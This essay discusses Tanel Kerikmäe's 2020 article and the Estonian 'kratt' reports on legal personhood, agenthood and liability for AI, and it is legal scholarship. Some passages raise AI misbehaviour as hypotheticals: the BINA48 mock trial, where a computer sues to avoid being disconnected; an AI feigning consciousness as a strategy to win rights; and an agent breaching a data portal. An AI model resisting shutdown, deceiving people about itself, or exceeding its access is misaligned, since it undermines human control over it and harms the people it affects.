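# Tanel Kerikmäe on legal personhood, agenthood and liability for artificial intelligence

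## Who is Tanel Kerikmäe, and what did the 2020 article ask?

Tanel Kerikmäe (1969–2025) was an Estonian legal scholar who specialised in European Union law and the law of new technologies. He directed the Department of Law at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) and worked on the legal side of Estonia's first national plan for artificial intelligence. In *Legal Person- or Agenthood of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2020), Kerikmäe, Müürsepp and colleagues asked whether the law should recognise AI systems as persons, or at least as agents that act for somebody else. They concluded that the AI of the time gave no reason to seriously consider either.

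The question arises because legal systems treat people, companies and states as holders of rights and duties, and nearly everything else, including AI systems, as things that they own, use or answer for. This works fairly well while a machine does what its owner tells it to do. It works less well when a system learns from data and then causes harm that neither its maker nor its user foresaw, since the injured person may find nobody who is plainly at fault. Some lawyers and politicians have therefore suggested giving the most advanced systems part of the legal status that people and companies have. The European Parliament raised one such idea in 2017 under the name "electronic persons".

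### A European lawyer who turned to technology

Kerikmäe came from Tartu and belonged to the generation of Estonian lawyers who were young when Soviet rule ended. His early work dealt with rebuilding the state, including returning property to its former owners, and he then turned to Estonia's place in the European Union. His colleague Katrin Nyman-Metcalf recalls in *In memoriam* (2025) that in the early 2000s most government officials had his textbook on EU law on their desks. In 2009 he joined TalTech and defended his doctoral thesis on how a country can be a good member of the Union and still stand up for its own convictions. By the end of his career he held a chair in European legal policy and technology law, according to Ho Chi Minh City University of Law's *In Memoriam* (2025).

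When Kerikmäe died on 1 August 2025, he was working on the use of algorithms in resolving disputes, the risk of bias, and automation as a way to give more people access to justice. In this work, he treated AI as a tool for courts and lawyers. He took the same view at a TalTech seminar on whether anyone can offer legal services in the age of AI, where he warned about inaccurate data and biased algorithms and advised lawyers to stay open but critical. Archil Chochia, a senior research fellow in the department, took over as its director on 1 February 2026, following a council vote in December.

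Kerikmäe contributed to Estonian policy on AI just before the article. In October 2018 the Government Office opened a tender for a study of the legal problems that AI would raise, and TalTech carried out the study with the law firm Tehver and Partners. Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe (2019) summarised the results for Estonian lawyers in *Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* ("How to live with kratts?"). A kratt is a creature of Estonian folklore, and officials borrowed the word for any application that uses AI to perform a specific function. The group concluded that kratts are tools of the people who use them, and that Estonia needed clearer liability rules but no general "kratt act".

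Sources differ on how senior his role was. An undated biographical note, *Tanel Kerikmäe*, describes him as head of the research group that prepared the legal strategy. The report of Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) names Reet Pärgmäe, a project manager at TalTech, as head of the legal working group and lists Kerikmäe as one of its professors. Probably he led the academic work and Pärgmäe ran the project. Either way, he came to the question of AI personhood after several months of practical work on who should pay when an AI system does damage.

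### The article and its answer

The article appeared on pages 73 to 92 of volume 8, number 2, of *Acta Baltica Historiae et Philosophiae Scientiarum*, a journal for the history and philosophy of science. Its five authors are Kerikmäe, the philosopher Peeter Müürsepp, Henri Mart Pihl, Ondrej Hamuľák and Hovsep Kocharyan. Müürsepp was also the journal's editor-in-chief, although the volume's library record, under *Acta Baltica historiae et philosophiae scientiarum* (2020), lists Ave Mets and Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen as guest editors of the autumn issue. Müürsepp, Mets and Pietarinen (2020) explain in *Foreword* that the issue was about the philosophy and history of technology. So the authors were writing for philosophers at least as much as for lawyers, and in the abstract they promise an analysis from both "moral-ethical and practical perspectives".

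The authors observe that some AI systems already do several tasks better than people, and that some even behave like people to an extent. They ask whether the law should therefore give such systems personhood, agenthood, or both. In the abstract, they recall earlier disputes over the legal status of slaves and indigenous peoples, but distinguish them because those disputes were about human beings.

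Kerikmäe and colleagues answer in two parts. First, they hold that existing AI systems are so far from human that nobody needs to consider a new status for them. They made that judgement in 2020, and it might not hold for more advanced systems. Second, they argue that a legal status would put obligations on the AI, that obligations bring rights with them, and that humans are not ready to grant such rights and "might never get that far". Better technology alone would not settle this second point, because it depends on people's readiness.

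### The thesis behind the article

Much of the article's material comes from Pihl's bachelor's thesis in law, *The Risks and Challenges of Legal Person- or Agenthood of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2020), which he defended at TalTech on 8 June 2020 with Kerikmäe as supervisor. The article came out that autumn under the same title without the first five words. The thesis is a little over 9,000 words long and is based on a reading of legal literature and reports by expert groups. In it, Pihl asked what practical and moral reasons there might be for granting AI legal personhood or agenthood, and what risks would follow.

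The article and the thesis share more than similar titles. The library record of the article by Kerikmäe and colleagues lists "the missing something argument" and "practice run" as keywords, and both expressions appear in the thesis. The missing something argument is the claim that an AI equal to humans in ability and behaviour would still lack something essential that every human has. The practice run is the suggestion that a limited legal status for AI could prepare the law for people whose implants have changed their abilities. Pihl describes current AI as "so far removed from humans" that comparing the two makes little sense, and the article's abstract uses the same phrase in its conclusion. The thesis also makes the step from obligations to rights in nearly the same language.

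The two texts differ on what should happen next. Pihl rejects personhood and agenthood for now, but he recommends that lawmakers consider a separate classification for the most sophisticated systems, perhaps with one class for health care and another for finance. He also thinks the topic is worth revisiting as the technology improves and the economic gains become clearer. The abstract contains no such recommendation, and its last sentence is much more sceptical than anything in Pihl's conclusion. Either the co-authors talked him out of the idea or they gave it less weight.

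For that reason the thesis is useful for tracing how the argument developed, but it is weak evidence of what Kerikmäe himself believed. Pihl declared that he had written it independently. On the form, the supervisor certified only that the paper "conforms to requirements in force", and supervisors often pass work they disagree with. This account relies on the abstract for the five authors' conclusions and on the thesis for the detailed reasoning.

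### The machines in question

Pihl uses the European Commission's 2018 definition of AI, which covers systems that analyse their surroundings and act with some autonomy to reach specific goals, but he considers only the most advanced of these systems. He excludes robot vacuum cleaners and simple smart devices.

He gives four examples. Sophia, a humanoid robot that the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics built in 2016, could hold conversations on predetermined topics and received Saudi Arabian citizenship in 2017. Nadine, a companion robot from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, remembered the people it had met and answered them in several languages. The other two were programs without a body. VITAL assessed biotechnology investments for the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures, which made it a board observer with a vote on investments. Alicia T analysed data for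 the Nordic software company Tieto, which made it a member of a business unit's leadership team.

Pihl thought the two programs were more capable in their intended roles and more commercially valuable than the two robots, though the robots drew more attention. All four belong to the 2010s, before chatbots and software agents built on large language models came into wide use. "Current" AI in the thesis and the article refers to roughly this level of technology.

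The titles given to these systems can mislead. A company may let a program vote on its investments, but the program is still something the company owns or uses. Sophia's citizenship is different because a state granted it, though Pihl does not treat it as settling the robot's legal status anywhere else.

### Persons, agents and objects

Four legal categories recur throughout the debate. The first is the natural person, the law's term for a human being. The status does not depend on what the individual can do, so a child is a natural person from birth at the latest, long before he or she can read or sign a contract.

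A legal person, as the term is used here, is a non-human body that the law allows to hold its own rights and duties. A company, for example, can own a building, make a contract, sue a supplier and be sued by that supplier. Lawyers also use "legal person" more broadly for anything that holds rights or duties, including a child. *Legal Personhood*, an introductory volume from Cambridge, uses the broad sense, as does the definition that Pihl takes from Bryant Smith's 1928 article in the *Yale Law Journal*.

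A legal agent acts for someone else, the principal, in dealings with third parties. For example, when an employee signs an order for a firm within the limits of the job, the order binds the firm. Legal agenthood for AI would mean that a system could make decisions that bind its principal, human or company, in the same way.

AI systems are legal objects today, which means they are things over which persons hold rights. A car is also a legal object. Its owner can sell, lend or scrap it, and if it injures somebody, the victim has a claim against the driver, the owner or perhaps the manufacturer, but never against the car.

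Agenthood is the least settled of these ideas when applied to a machine. An employee who signs for a firm is already a person, with a salary, duties and a bank account, whereas an AI agent would have no legal status except agenthood. Pihl describes agenthood in two ways that are not quite consistent. In his definition, the agent's decisions simply bind the principal. Later he presents agenthood as a smaller set of rights and obligations belonging to the AI itself, and as a way to give it legal responsibility. But on Smith's definition, imposing a legal duty on something makes it a legal person, so an AI agent with its own duties would be a person, if a minor one. Agenthood is therefore distinct from personhood only in Pihl's first sense, where the system binds its principal and owes nothing itself. The article's point about obligations and rights applies least to that sense.

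Slavery in ancient Rome is a grim precedent for agency without personhood. Pihl cites Ugo Pagallo, who points out in *The Laws of Robots* (2013) that Roman slaves were not legal persons but were still accountable, to a certain degree, in business law.

A legislature could almost certainly make an AI system a legal person if it wanted to. Companies are persons because lawmakers found it useful for them to own property and make contracts, and some jurisdictions have extended the status to idols or buildings. Countries can differ on whether the same entity is a person or an object. Pihl adds the example of the European Union, which existed for almost two decades without legal personality. Legal systems have also denied full status to human beings, and the central examples in *Legal Personhood* are slaves and women. Pihl quotes the legal scholar J. Gaakeer's remark that a human being is a person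 before the law because the law says so.

Pihl recounts a mock trial held at an International Bar Association conference in 2003. Lawyers argued the imaginary case of BINA48, an intelligent computer that sought a court order to stop a corporation from disconnecting it. The jury sided with the computer five to one. The judge set the verdict aside, but did not rule that a computer could never have the right to bring a case. He reasoned that this right comes from the legislature, and he doubted that a court could create it alone.

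Pihl accepts this, as do the Russian scholars Dremliuga, Kuznetcov and Mamychev, whose 2019 paper on criteria for AI personhood he draws on. People make the law for their own purposes, and nothing fundamental prevents them from giving an AI system rights and duties. The disagreement is about whether they have a good enough reason to do so.

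## Why did the article reject both personhood and agenthood?

Kerikmäe and colleagues rejected a new status for AI in a few sentences of their abstract. Pihl gave the more detailed reasoning in his thesis, where he considered natural personhood, legal personhood and agenthood separately.

### Natural personhood and the "missing something"

Pihl thought natural personhood was the least likely status for AI and gave it the least space. He cited a 2019 report by Andrea Renda for the think tank CEPS, which found no sign that AI would soon develop human-like awareness. He also imagined an AI that asks for human rights and no longer wants to be property. He noted that many scholars would reply with the "missing something" argument, though they disagree about whether AI lacks a soul, a will or something else.

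Pihl doubted this reply. He thought it came from how little people understand about themselves, and he compared it to asking whether two closed boxes hold the same things. Someone who examines both from the outside can guess that the contents match, but cannot be certain of it or show that they differ.

The argument is much older than the thesis. The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum discussed it in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), and Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010) reviewed his replies in *Bridging the Accountability Gap*. Solum answered the objection that machines have no soul by saying that the law of a society with many religions needs reasons that people of any faith or none can accept. He thought that whether a machine could have consciousness or feelings was an empirical question that nobody could settle in advance. Koops and colleagues added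 that if an AI pretended to be conscious as a strategy for obtaining rights, people would be tempted to conclude that it had at least some kind of consciousness.

Two of the article's authors had already written about what computers lack, and more specifically than the article does. In *Ethical Lawyer or Moral Computer*, Kerikmäe, Müürsepp and colleagues (2017) asked whether computers could take over legal decisions, rather than whether they should have a legal status. They borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which an all-knowing person writes down every fact in the world, including everyone's state of mind. The resulting book would not contain a single ethical judgement. Kerikmäe and colleagues argued that a computer might one day know as much as this person and still be lost when faced with ethical judgements.

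They also used John Searle's Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a manual. The answers look right, but the person understands nothing. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about something. He held that brains have this capacity because of their causal powers. Yet he allowed that a machine with the same causal powers could think, and Kerikmäe and colleagues accepted in 2017 that such a machine might be able to tell facts from values. On this view, good performance alone would prove little about whether a machine thinks, because that depends on how it works inside.

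In the 2020 abstract, Kerikmäe and colleagues use a simpler test, membership of the human species, to distinguish AI from slaves and indigenous peoples. The distinction is historically correct, and it helps explain why excluding those groups was wrong, since the law denied some human beings what it gave to others. The test is less useful as a general rule, because companies are legal persons without being human. It also would not answer someone who believed that an AI was conscious. Solum thought that future machines might change the concept of a person. Pihl mentioned John Locke's idea that equal faculties call for equal treatment, though he admitted that Locke had only members of the same species in mind.

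AI cannot be a natural person, mainly because the law reserves that term for human beings. Pihl accepted that lawmakers might eventually give AI rights and duties similar to those of people, but he expected them to create another category for it.

### Solum's trustee and the case of BINA48

The "missing something" argument has little bearing on legal personhood, since a company can be a legal person without a soul or feelings. To assess legal personhood, Pihl turned to another of Solum's thought experiments, about whether an AI could serve as a trustee. A trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, for instance by investing money and paying the income to a child.

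Solum imagined a program that takes over a trustee's work in stages. At first it only advises a human trustee, who makes the decisions. Once it invests better than the trustee, the founder of the trust orders the trustee to follow its advice, and the trustee does little more than sign letters. Finally the founder drops the human trustee, to save money or avoid the risk of embezzlement. The legal question is then whether the program itself can be the trustee.

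Solum called one difficulty the responsibility objection. A trustee who breaks a duty must compensate the trust and may face punishment, but a program has no money of its own. Solum thought insurance could cover much of the compensation, but punishment was a harder problem. Deterrence might be unnecessary if designers could make the program incapable of stealing. Retribution makes little sense for something that cannot judge right and wrong, and he could not think of a punishment that would teach the program anything. He concluded that ordinary civil liability might work, but criminal liability, or liability for intentional wrongdoing, was hard to imagine.

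The judgement objection is that a program that follows rules may lack the common sense to handle events nobody planned for, or the sense of fairness to depart from an instruction that has begun to defeat its own purpose. It may also be unable to decide what to do when somebody sues the trust. Pihl connected this to what AI researchers call the frame problem. He thought that no existing AI could detect that the framework it operates in had disappeared and work out a new course of action.

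Solum suggested a compromise in which the AI handles routine business and a human takes over in unforeseen cases. Pihl rejected it, saying it treated the symptoms and did not produce a "true trustee". Solum had already considered this complaint and argued that if unforeseen cases are rare, the AI is the trustee for most practical purposes, and probably a cheap one. Koops and colleagues thought that parts of the judgement objection were weak even in 2010, because a system that can adjust its own rules may cope with changed circumstances, and companies cannot handle a lawsuit by themselves either. They thought only the difficulty with moral choices remained.

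Pihl required more of an AI than the law requires of a company, which can exercise care or appear in court only through people. But companies have people to act for them. Simon Chesterman observes in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that the usual non-human legal persons are groups of human actors, although some truly non-human entities also have the status. When a court fines a company, its shareholders lose money and its directors may lose their jobs. If an AI trustee had nobody behind it, no one would bear the loss. The comparison with companies therefore helps the case for AI personhood only if somebody also provides the money and makes the difficult decisions.

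The mock trial over the computer BINA48 raised the question of consciousness again. The corporation's side argued that the machine had to prove it was conscious and not merely imitating consciousness. BINA48's side answered that it was conscious because it processed information from the world, and that it would lose experiences every second it was offline. The jury voted for the computer, but this is weak evidence because the case was fictional and the jury tiny. Still, the vote suggests that a good lawyer might persuade people to side with a machine long before philosophers agree on what consciousness is.

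### Agenthood and the Roman slave

Agenthood appears to avoid many of these difficulties because it asks for less. To explain it, Pihl used a scheme from Ugo Pagallo's *The Laws of Robots*, which separates three levels at which the law might deal with a robot:

- The robot is a legal person in the full sense, with constitutional rights of its own.
- The robot is accountable in contracts and business, without being a person.
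- The robot has no status, and the law creates new kinds of human responsibility for what it does.

Pihl placed agenthood at the middle level, along with Pagallo's example of Roman slaves. A master could set aside a fund, the peculium, for a slave to trade with, and creditors could claim against the master up to the fund's value. An AI system that traded with a fixed sum of its owner's money would be in a similar position. Pihl liked the idea of granting very specific areas of responsibility, because lawmakers could experiment and find the weak points in both the technology and the law.

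Modern law presents an obstacle that he did not mention. Koops and colleagues point out that a computer program cannot currently be a legal agent, because an agent must already be a legal person. The requirement matters because the other party to a contract can sue an agent who signs without the principal's permission or for a principal who does not exist. That right would be worthless against a program with no assets and no standing in court. Lawmakers would therefore have to give the AI agent a small amount of personhood or make the principal responsible for everything it does. The second option would make the system very close to an ordinary tool.

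### Benefits and costs

Pihl thinks the biggest practical benefit of a legal status would be to assign liability more precisely. When several companies have built, trained and operated a system, an injured person may struggle to find out which was responsible. Carefully written agenthood contracts could give the system particular responsibilities, and insurance and strict liability (a duty to compensate even without fault) would ensure that somebody pays. But a legislature can impose insurance and strict liability without creating a new status, by requiring a machine's owner to insure it and pay for the harm it causes, as many legislatures do with cars.

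The other practical benefit Pihl saw was that lawmakers could practise on AI. He thought implants might one day force the law to create several categories of human being, and that mistakes would matter less if lawmakers made them with AI first. The argument is imaginative but not strong. A person with an implant is already a person, so the law would have to decide whether to treat that person differently from others, whereas with AI it would have to decide whether to admit something that has never had the status. Pihl also calls the consequences of this practice "relatively low", but in his conclusion he expects a new status to cause "chaos" in legislation.

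His moral case for generosity is more tentative. He quotes an Estonian proverb that the dog treats the village as the village treats the dog, and wonders whether a superior AI might one day judge people by how they treated it. He admits that it may be foolish to think of AI in such human terms.

The first drawback he names is that an AI could become a scapegoat. If it could bear responsibility in its own name, its owners could blame it and keep their money. The danger is real but not new, since people also use companies to limit their potential losses. Koops and colleagues note that legal systems respond by requiring companies to register publicly and, in most cases, to hold some minimum capital. Lawmakers could require the same of an AI person, though the more capital they required, the less an owner would gain from creating one.

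Punishment is the other large problem, and Pihl considers it one of the main reasons why legal personhood is far off. The difficulty is smaller in civil cases and for narrow agenthood, where an insurer or the principal can pay. He also argues that it is useful to have a "slave" that does what people want without having a say, and that people have little reason to take on more responsibility than they need. This explains why owners might resist a change, but it would be a poor defence if an AI had interests of its own.

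Lawyers have remained interested in a separate classification for AI, which Pihl favoured and the article's abstract leaves out. Baeyaert's *Beyond Personhood* (2025) proposes limited legal recognition for AI in high-stakes fields such as finance and medical diagnosis, which are close to the two fields Pihl named. Humans would remain ultimately accountable, and the AI would not gain the broader rights of people or companies. Baeyaert argues that this could close gaps in liability and oversight. It would also avoid much of the scapegoat problem, but if a human is ultimately accountable, recognising the AI may add little to a well-drafted rule about that human's liability.

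### Would duties for AI require rights for AI?

The abstract's most important claim is that if the law imposed obligations on AI, it would also have to grant "certain rights in relation to those obligations". This is because, as Pihl writes in his thesis, rights and obligations do not exist without each other in a legal system.

This is true in one sense, but the rights usually belong to somebody else. If a driver has a duty to compensate an injured cyclist, the cyclist has a right to compensation from the driver, but nothing follows about the driver's own rights. Similarly, an AI system's duty to pay a victim would give the victim a right against the system, or against whatever fund covered its liabilities. Kerikmäe and colleagues need a further premise to conclude that the AI itself must have rights.

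They could argue that it is unfair for anyone to carry burdens without receiving protection. That argument is persuasive for human beings, and Roman slavery shows what happens when the law ignores it. But it applies only to something that can be wronged, and the authors do not think existing AI is anywhere near human.

A more practical premise is that whoever has a duty needs the means to carry it out. An AI that must pay damages has to own money, and a court has to hear its side if it is to defend itself against a false claim. This argument works, but it supports only modest rights to own property, make contracts and go to court, not a right to freedom or life. Companies have much the same rights, and people who happily deal with companies every day might not find it so hard to grant such rights to an AI.

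Pihl's own example of animals counts against a tight link between protection and duties. Laws protect animals without asking them to do anything in return, and he describes these laws as limits that humans place on themselves. Duties can probably exist without protection too. The broad definition in *Legal Personhood*, "rights and/or duties", also allows one without the other.

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), the Finnish legal philosopher Visa Kurki applies what he calls the Bundle Theory to AI, without taking a side on whether AI systems should be persons. Under this theory, personhood is a bundle of separate but connected elements, such as owning property, suing in court and being responsible for a wrong. A legislature could give an AI some of them and withhold the rest. Kurki's earlier article in Finnish, *Voiko tekoäly olla oikeussubjekti?* ("Can an artificial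 intelligence be a legal person?"), separates the rights of AI from its regulation as a danger and its role in commerce. Kurki argues there that AI systems could hold rights if they became sentient, or if people took them to represent human interests. He adds that holding an AI legally responsible might also make sense.

This criticism does not apply to a political version of the authors' worry. Koops and colleagues warn that once an entity is a legal person, somebody may claim human rights on its behalf, even if the entity cannot reflect on itself. A legislature might intend to create only a duty to pay, and campaigners and courts might then add further rights. That is a prediction about how people would behave, and lawmakers could reduce the risk by stating clearly which rights they were withholding.

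Kerikmäe and colleagues still seem right that people are not ready to grant such rights. In *Should AIs be people too*, the Future of Life Institute, which opposes AI personhood, cites a June 2026 poll of registered voters in which 77% said that AI should always remain a tool under human control, and only 11% thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. But the United Foundation for AI Rights, a campaign group, has compared bans on AI personhood to laws that once denied women the vote, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026. The poll also records opinion at only one moment, so it cannot show that people "might never get that far".

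### Which reasons weaken as AI improves?

The claim that AI is "so far removed from humans" has aged the most. Pihl's examples were machines such as Sophia and VITAL. By late 2026, AI agents were carrying out long, open-ended software and research tasks for companies with little supervision. Limited ability is therefore no longer a reason to dismiss the question of their legal status.

The judgement objection is also weaker than it was. Solum was thinking of expert systems, which applied rules people had written. Current models learn from data and can often deal with situations their designers never described. They still make mistakes, including moral ones, so a careful founder would keep a human available. Even Milei conceded that letting AIs use independent judgement in unpredictable environments "entails real risks".

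Progress in AI matters less to the other reasons. A more capable AI would make a more convincing scapegoat, and it would be no easier to punish unless it had something of its own to lose. Better performance also wouldn't settle whether it was conscious, at least for those who agree with Searle. Distance from humans may also be the wrong test for legal status. Wojtczak (2021), in *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity*, calls it a myth that sentience and reason are the criteria for legal status, and notes that comparisons with animals and companies suggest a single ranking by likeness to human beings. A company is very unlike a human being, but the law made it a person because that was useful. By that standard, Kerikmäe and colleagues could have accepted that AI would one day match people in every task and still asked what anyone would gain from making it a person.

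## Who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm?

Supporters of a legal status for AI often argue that it would help injured people get compensation, and Pihl saw this as its biggest practical benefit. The law usually makes somebody pay for harm because they were careless or made a defective product. If the harm involves a system that keeps learning, the victim may be unable to show either.

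Estonian lawyers described this problem in a 2017 report on self-driving vehicles, known as the "kratt law" report. Pihlakas (2018) collected and lightly reworded the report's passages on liability in *Vastutuse omistamise tehnoloogiate teemaga seonduvad väljavõtted "kratiseaduse" raportist*. In one example, a self-driving car approaches a junction, detects another vehicle and drives on, because it has learned from earlier driving to treat such junctions as ones where it has priority. No programmer wrote that rule, and the owner was not steering.

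Under Estonian law, a person hit by a self-driving car who claimed against the producer had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. That is hard when the relevant evidence is in software that the victim cannot inspect. The drafters considered putting a "black box" recorder in each car, but this left open who would own the data and when a producer would have to hand it over.

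### The robot-agent

The 2017 report offered four scenarios for changing the law. The most ambitious would have created a new category, the robot-agent. An owner would enter an intelligent robot in a public register, and the robot would gain a limited capacity to hold rights or perform legal acts. It would be neither a thing nor a person, and courts would apply the rules for one or the other as needed. A robot without this capacity would remain a thing, and whoever possessed it could be strictly liable for the harm it caused.

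The other scenarios were more modest. One treated the robot much as Estonian law treats an animal, but let the owner consent to contracts through the robot. Another gave robots no legal capacity and put the duties of producers and keepers into a separate robotics act. The last changed only the rules for motor vehicles.

The drafters borrowed several ideas from the law on people with limited capacity to make contracts. A robot's keeper could act as its guardian, approve particular transactions, or use a "pocket money rule" that lets the robot spend a fixed sum on anything. The register would show the limits in real time, so a shop could check them before selling to a robot. The pocket money rule is close to the Roman peculium. It would work reasonably well for a machine that orders its own spare parts.

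Even the robot-agent, the closest Estonia came to legal agenthood for machines, left people and companies to pay for injuries. The drafters saw no reason, in the foreseeable future, to hold a robot itself responsible for accidents or crimes. They also thought that making robots persons was neither necessary nor sensible, since a robot pursues goals that its producer or keeper has set.

They did mention other scholars' proposals for a compensation fund, and for a state insurance fund that would replace civil liability for self-driving accidents. The idea has lasted, and Luik and Kinkar (2025), who study liability and insurance for autonomous vehicles, asked in an earlier article whether insurance would one day replace the law of civil wrongs.

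### What Kerikmäe's group proposed

TalTech and Tehver and Partners carried out their analysis from December 2018 to April 2019. They interviewed companies that built or used kratts, consulted officials, and compared Estonia with countries that had similar legal systems. As Kerikmäe and colleagues reported in the journal *Õiguskeel*, the group thought that a kratt expresses human will, directly or indirectly, because it carries out a task set by a human, even if it has been given a great deal of freedom. The group judged that a "superkratt" with a will of its own was impossible then and in the near future, and so needed no regulation.

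This is a good argument against a special kratt law, but it doesn't explain well why the user should pay. Nobody wanted the car to drive through the junction, so it is a stretch to say the accident expressed anyone's will. Estonia's AI Taskforce, whose report included the legal group's conclusions, argued more convincingly that people who benefit from self-learning software should bear the cost of its errors, even unpredictable ones. That principle would still apply to a superkratt, as long as somebody was profiting from it.

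The Taskforce also advised against making AI a subject of law, because it thought this would create "illusionary legal certainty" and leave the question of liability unsolved. It also rejected the other part of the robot-agent scheme, a central register.

#### Attribution

The group's main proposal was that when a public body uses a kratt to carry out its duties, the law should treat the kratt's actions as the body's own. The body could not escape liability by blaming the developer. The Taskforce added that the body could not blame errors in the data either. If the body had not done enough, before and during use, to make sure the kratt worked properly, the law would treat the damage as wrongfully caused.

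A case from Houston shows why such a rule is useful. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's plan for legislation on algorithms, *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus* (2020), describes a school authority that used an algorithm in dismissing teachers. In court the authority could not explain how the algorithm worked and argued that the technology was outside its possession and control. Under the Estonian proposal, that would have been no defence to a claim for damages.

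Ivo Pilving, who has chaired the administrative law chamber of Estonia's Supreme Court, took a similar view of responsibility. In *Kratid võimu juures*, Pilving (2023) made the public body's responsibility one of his main points and wrote that a kratt must not be treated as a person. He also thought product liability unsuitable for the public sector. But he wanted a law on state kratts, with a minister or someone higher authorising their use, whereas Kerikmäe's group had thought amending existing laws would be enough.

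For private users, Kerikmäe and colleagues wrote more cautiously in *Õiguskeel*, saying only that a general attribution rule was worth considering, though the Taskforce recommended one outright. Such a rule would settle who had acted, but a court would still have to decide whether the act was wrongful. Suppose a company's robot knocks someone down after the company has taken every reasonable precaution. The victim may lose if the court looks at the company's precautions, but may win if it compares the robot's driving with that of a careful person. Lawmakers would have to specify which test applies.

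The rule would also cover AI agents that act only online. If an agent broke into a health insurer's data portal while its developer was running it, the law would treat the breach as the developer's act, even if no employee intended it. If a customer was running the agent, the customer would be liable first and could then try to recover the money from the developer. The insurer would still have to show a loss.

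#### Strict liability, insurance and proof

Kerikmäe's group suggested strict liability, backed by voluntary or compulsory insurance, for risky devices that people can control only to a limited extent. The user would compensate the victim and could then seek a contribution from a developer or producer that had failed in its own duties (a right called recourse). The victim would not have to work out which company wrote the faulty part of the system.

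The group did not want to apply strict liability to every kratt. Estonian law already imposes it for a "source of greater danger", such as a car or a nuclear power station. Software is not usually dangerous in that way, and the group saw no immediate need for a special rule putting kratts in the same category. The Taskforce preferred to let judges decide case by case. The group and the Taskforce both wanted more study of systems that directly affect life and health. Kerikmäe and colleagues called these systems "superkratts", although they had used the word elsewhere for a machine with an independent will.

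Leaving the matter to judges keeps the law flexible, but an injured person cannot know in advance whether strict liability will apply. The 2017 drafters had taken a firmer position on self-driving cars. Some Estonian lawyers had argued that people would not buy such cars if they had to pay for accidents they could not prevent. The drafters replied that compulsory traffic insurance would make the risk acceptable, as it does for ordinary cars.

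Producers were already liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but a producer could avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale. That defence is particularly useful to the maker of a system that changes after sale. The group also worried that consumers might find the burden of proof impossible to meet, and it recommended a review. It preferred to wait for the European Commission on product liability as a whole. The Commission had already asked experts to look at the rules.

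#### Crimes committed through a kratt

In criminal law, a person can commit an offence by using someone else as an instrument, for example by tricking a colleague into carrying stolen goods. Estonian law recognised only human instruments. Kerikmäe's group proposed adding kratts, so that a court could convict the person who used one to commit an offence. If a company used the kratt, the court could attribute the offence both to the company and to the manager or other responsible person who most directly controlled the kratt.

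The proposal avoids the problem of punishing a machine and suits deliberate misuse well, but it is less helpful when the machine does something unexpected. The 2017 report gave the example of a security program that learns to enter websites it classes as dangerous and destroy suspicious programs there. Those programs are other people's property, but the owner of the security program may have wanted only to protect a computer. Without intent or at least carelessness, a conviction would be hard to justify, and compensation would be more suitable.

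### One injury under four rules

The choice of liability rule can matter a great deal when nobody is at fault. For example, a grocery company uses a delivery robot that it bought from a producer. Over several months, the robot's software adapts to a path where cyclists nearly always give way. One morning a cyclist does not, the robot keeps going, and her injuries cost her €40,000 in treatment and lost earnings. The company maintained the robot properly and the producer tested it thoroughly, so a court finds that neither was careless.

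| Rule | Who pays the cyclist? | What she receives | Who bears the loss in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Nobody, because nobody was careless | €0 | The cyclist |
| Strict liability with recourse | The company or its insurer | €40,000 | The producer if the company proves a defect, otherwise the company or its insurer |
| Product liability | The producer, if she proves a defect that caused the injury | €40,000 or €0 | The producer or the cyclist |
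| Separate robot status with a €25,000 fund | The robot's fund | €25,000 | Whoever paid into the fund bears €25,000 and the cyclist €15,000 |

Under strict liability, the cyclist gets her money first, and the two companies argue about the defect afterwards. They can do this much more easily than she can because they have the robot, its records and the engineers. Under product liability, she has to make that argument herself. She might argue that a robot that stops yielding to cyclists is less safe than people are entitled to expect, but she would probably need an expert to prove it.

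The table assumes that robot status makes the robot liable in place of the company. This leaves the cyclist better off than the fault rule, which gives her nothing, but €15,000 worse off than strict liability. The company loses exactly that much less, so the robot has served as a scapegoat. A second victim might find the fund empty. Lawmakers could require a larger fund or let the cyclist claim the remaining €15,000 from the company, but they could do either without giving the robot any status.

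The case also exposes a weakness in the Estonian proposals. A judge might decide that a small robot moving at walking pace is not a source of greater danger. The cyclist would then have to rely on fault or product liability, and she could still end up with nothing.

### What became law

Estonia did not adopt all of the group's proposals. The Ministry of Justice's August 2020 paper listed Kerikmäe's analysis as its only study, alongside academic articles, but concentrated on fundamental rights and automated decisions by public bodies. The ministry objected to his suggestion that public bodies have a general power to issue decisions without direct human involvement. It thought that such a power, if unconditional, could breach the constitution, because taxation, social benefits and policing each need their own safeguards.

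The ministry's examples show why compensation is not always enough. In Sweden a faulty algorithm stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people, and in Spain 500,000 people missed out on help with their electricity bills. With an attribution rule, each of them would know whom to sue, but many people who have just lost a benefit cannot wait for a court. Jürgen, Kookmaa and Kerikmäe published *Kratiseadus pandi ootele* ("The kratt law has been put on hold") on 1 December 2020.

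Kerikmäe returned to liability the following year in *Machines are taking over* (Nyman-Metcalf and Kerikmäe, 2021), written with Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, who had also been in the research group. It drew on the Estonian work for international legal readers. According to TalTech, they found that some existing laws apply to AI quite easily, while others may require new thinking. Kerikmäe warned against "hasty decisions without involving important interest groups", which fits his group's earlier preference for amending existing laws and waiting for the Commission on product liability.

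The European Union has since dealt with much of what the group left to it. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new product liability directive, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and Estonia and the other member states have until that date to bring it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A producer can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update under its control.

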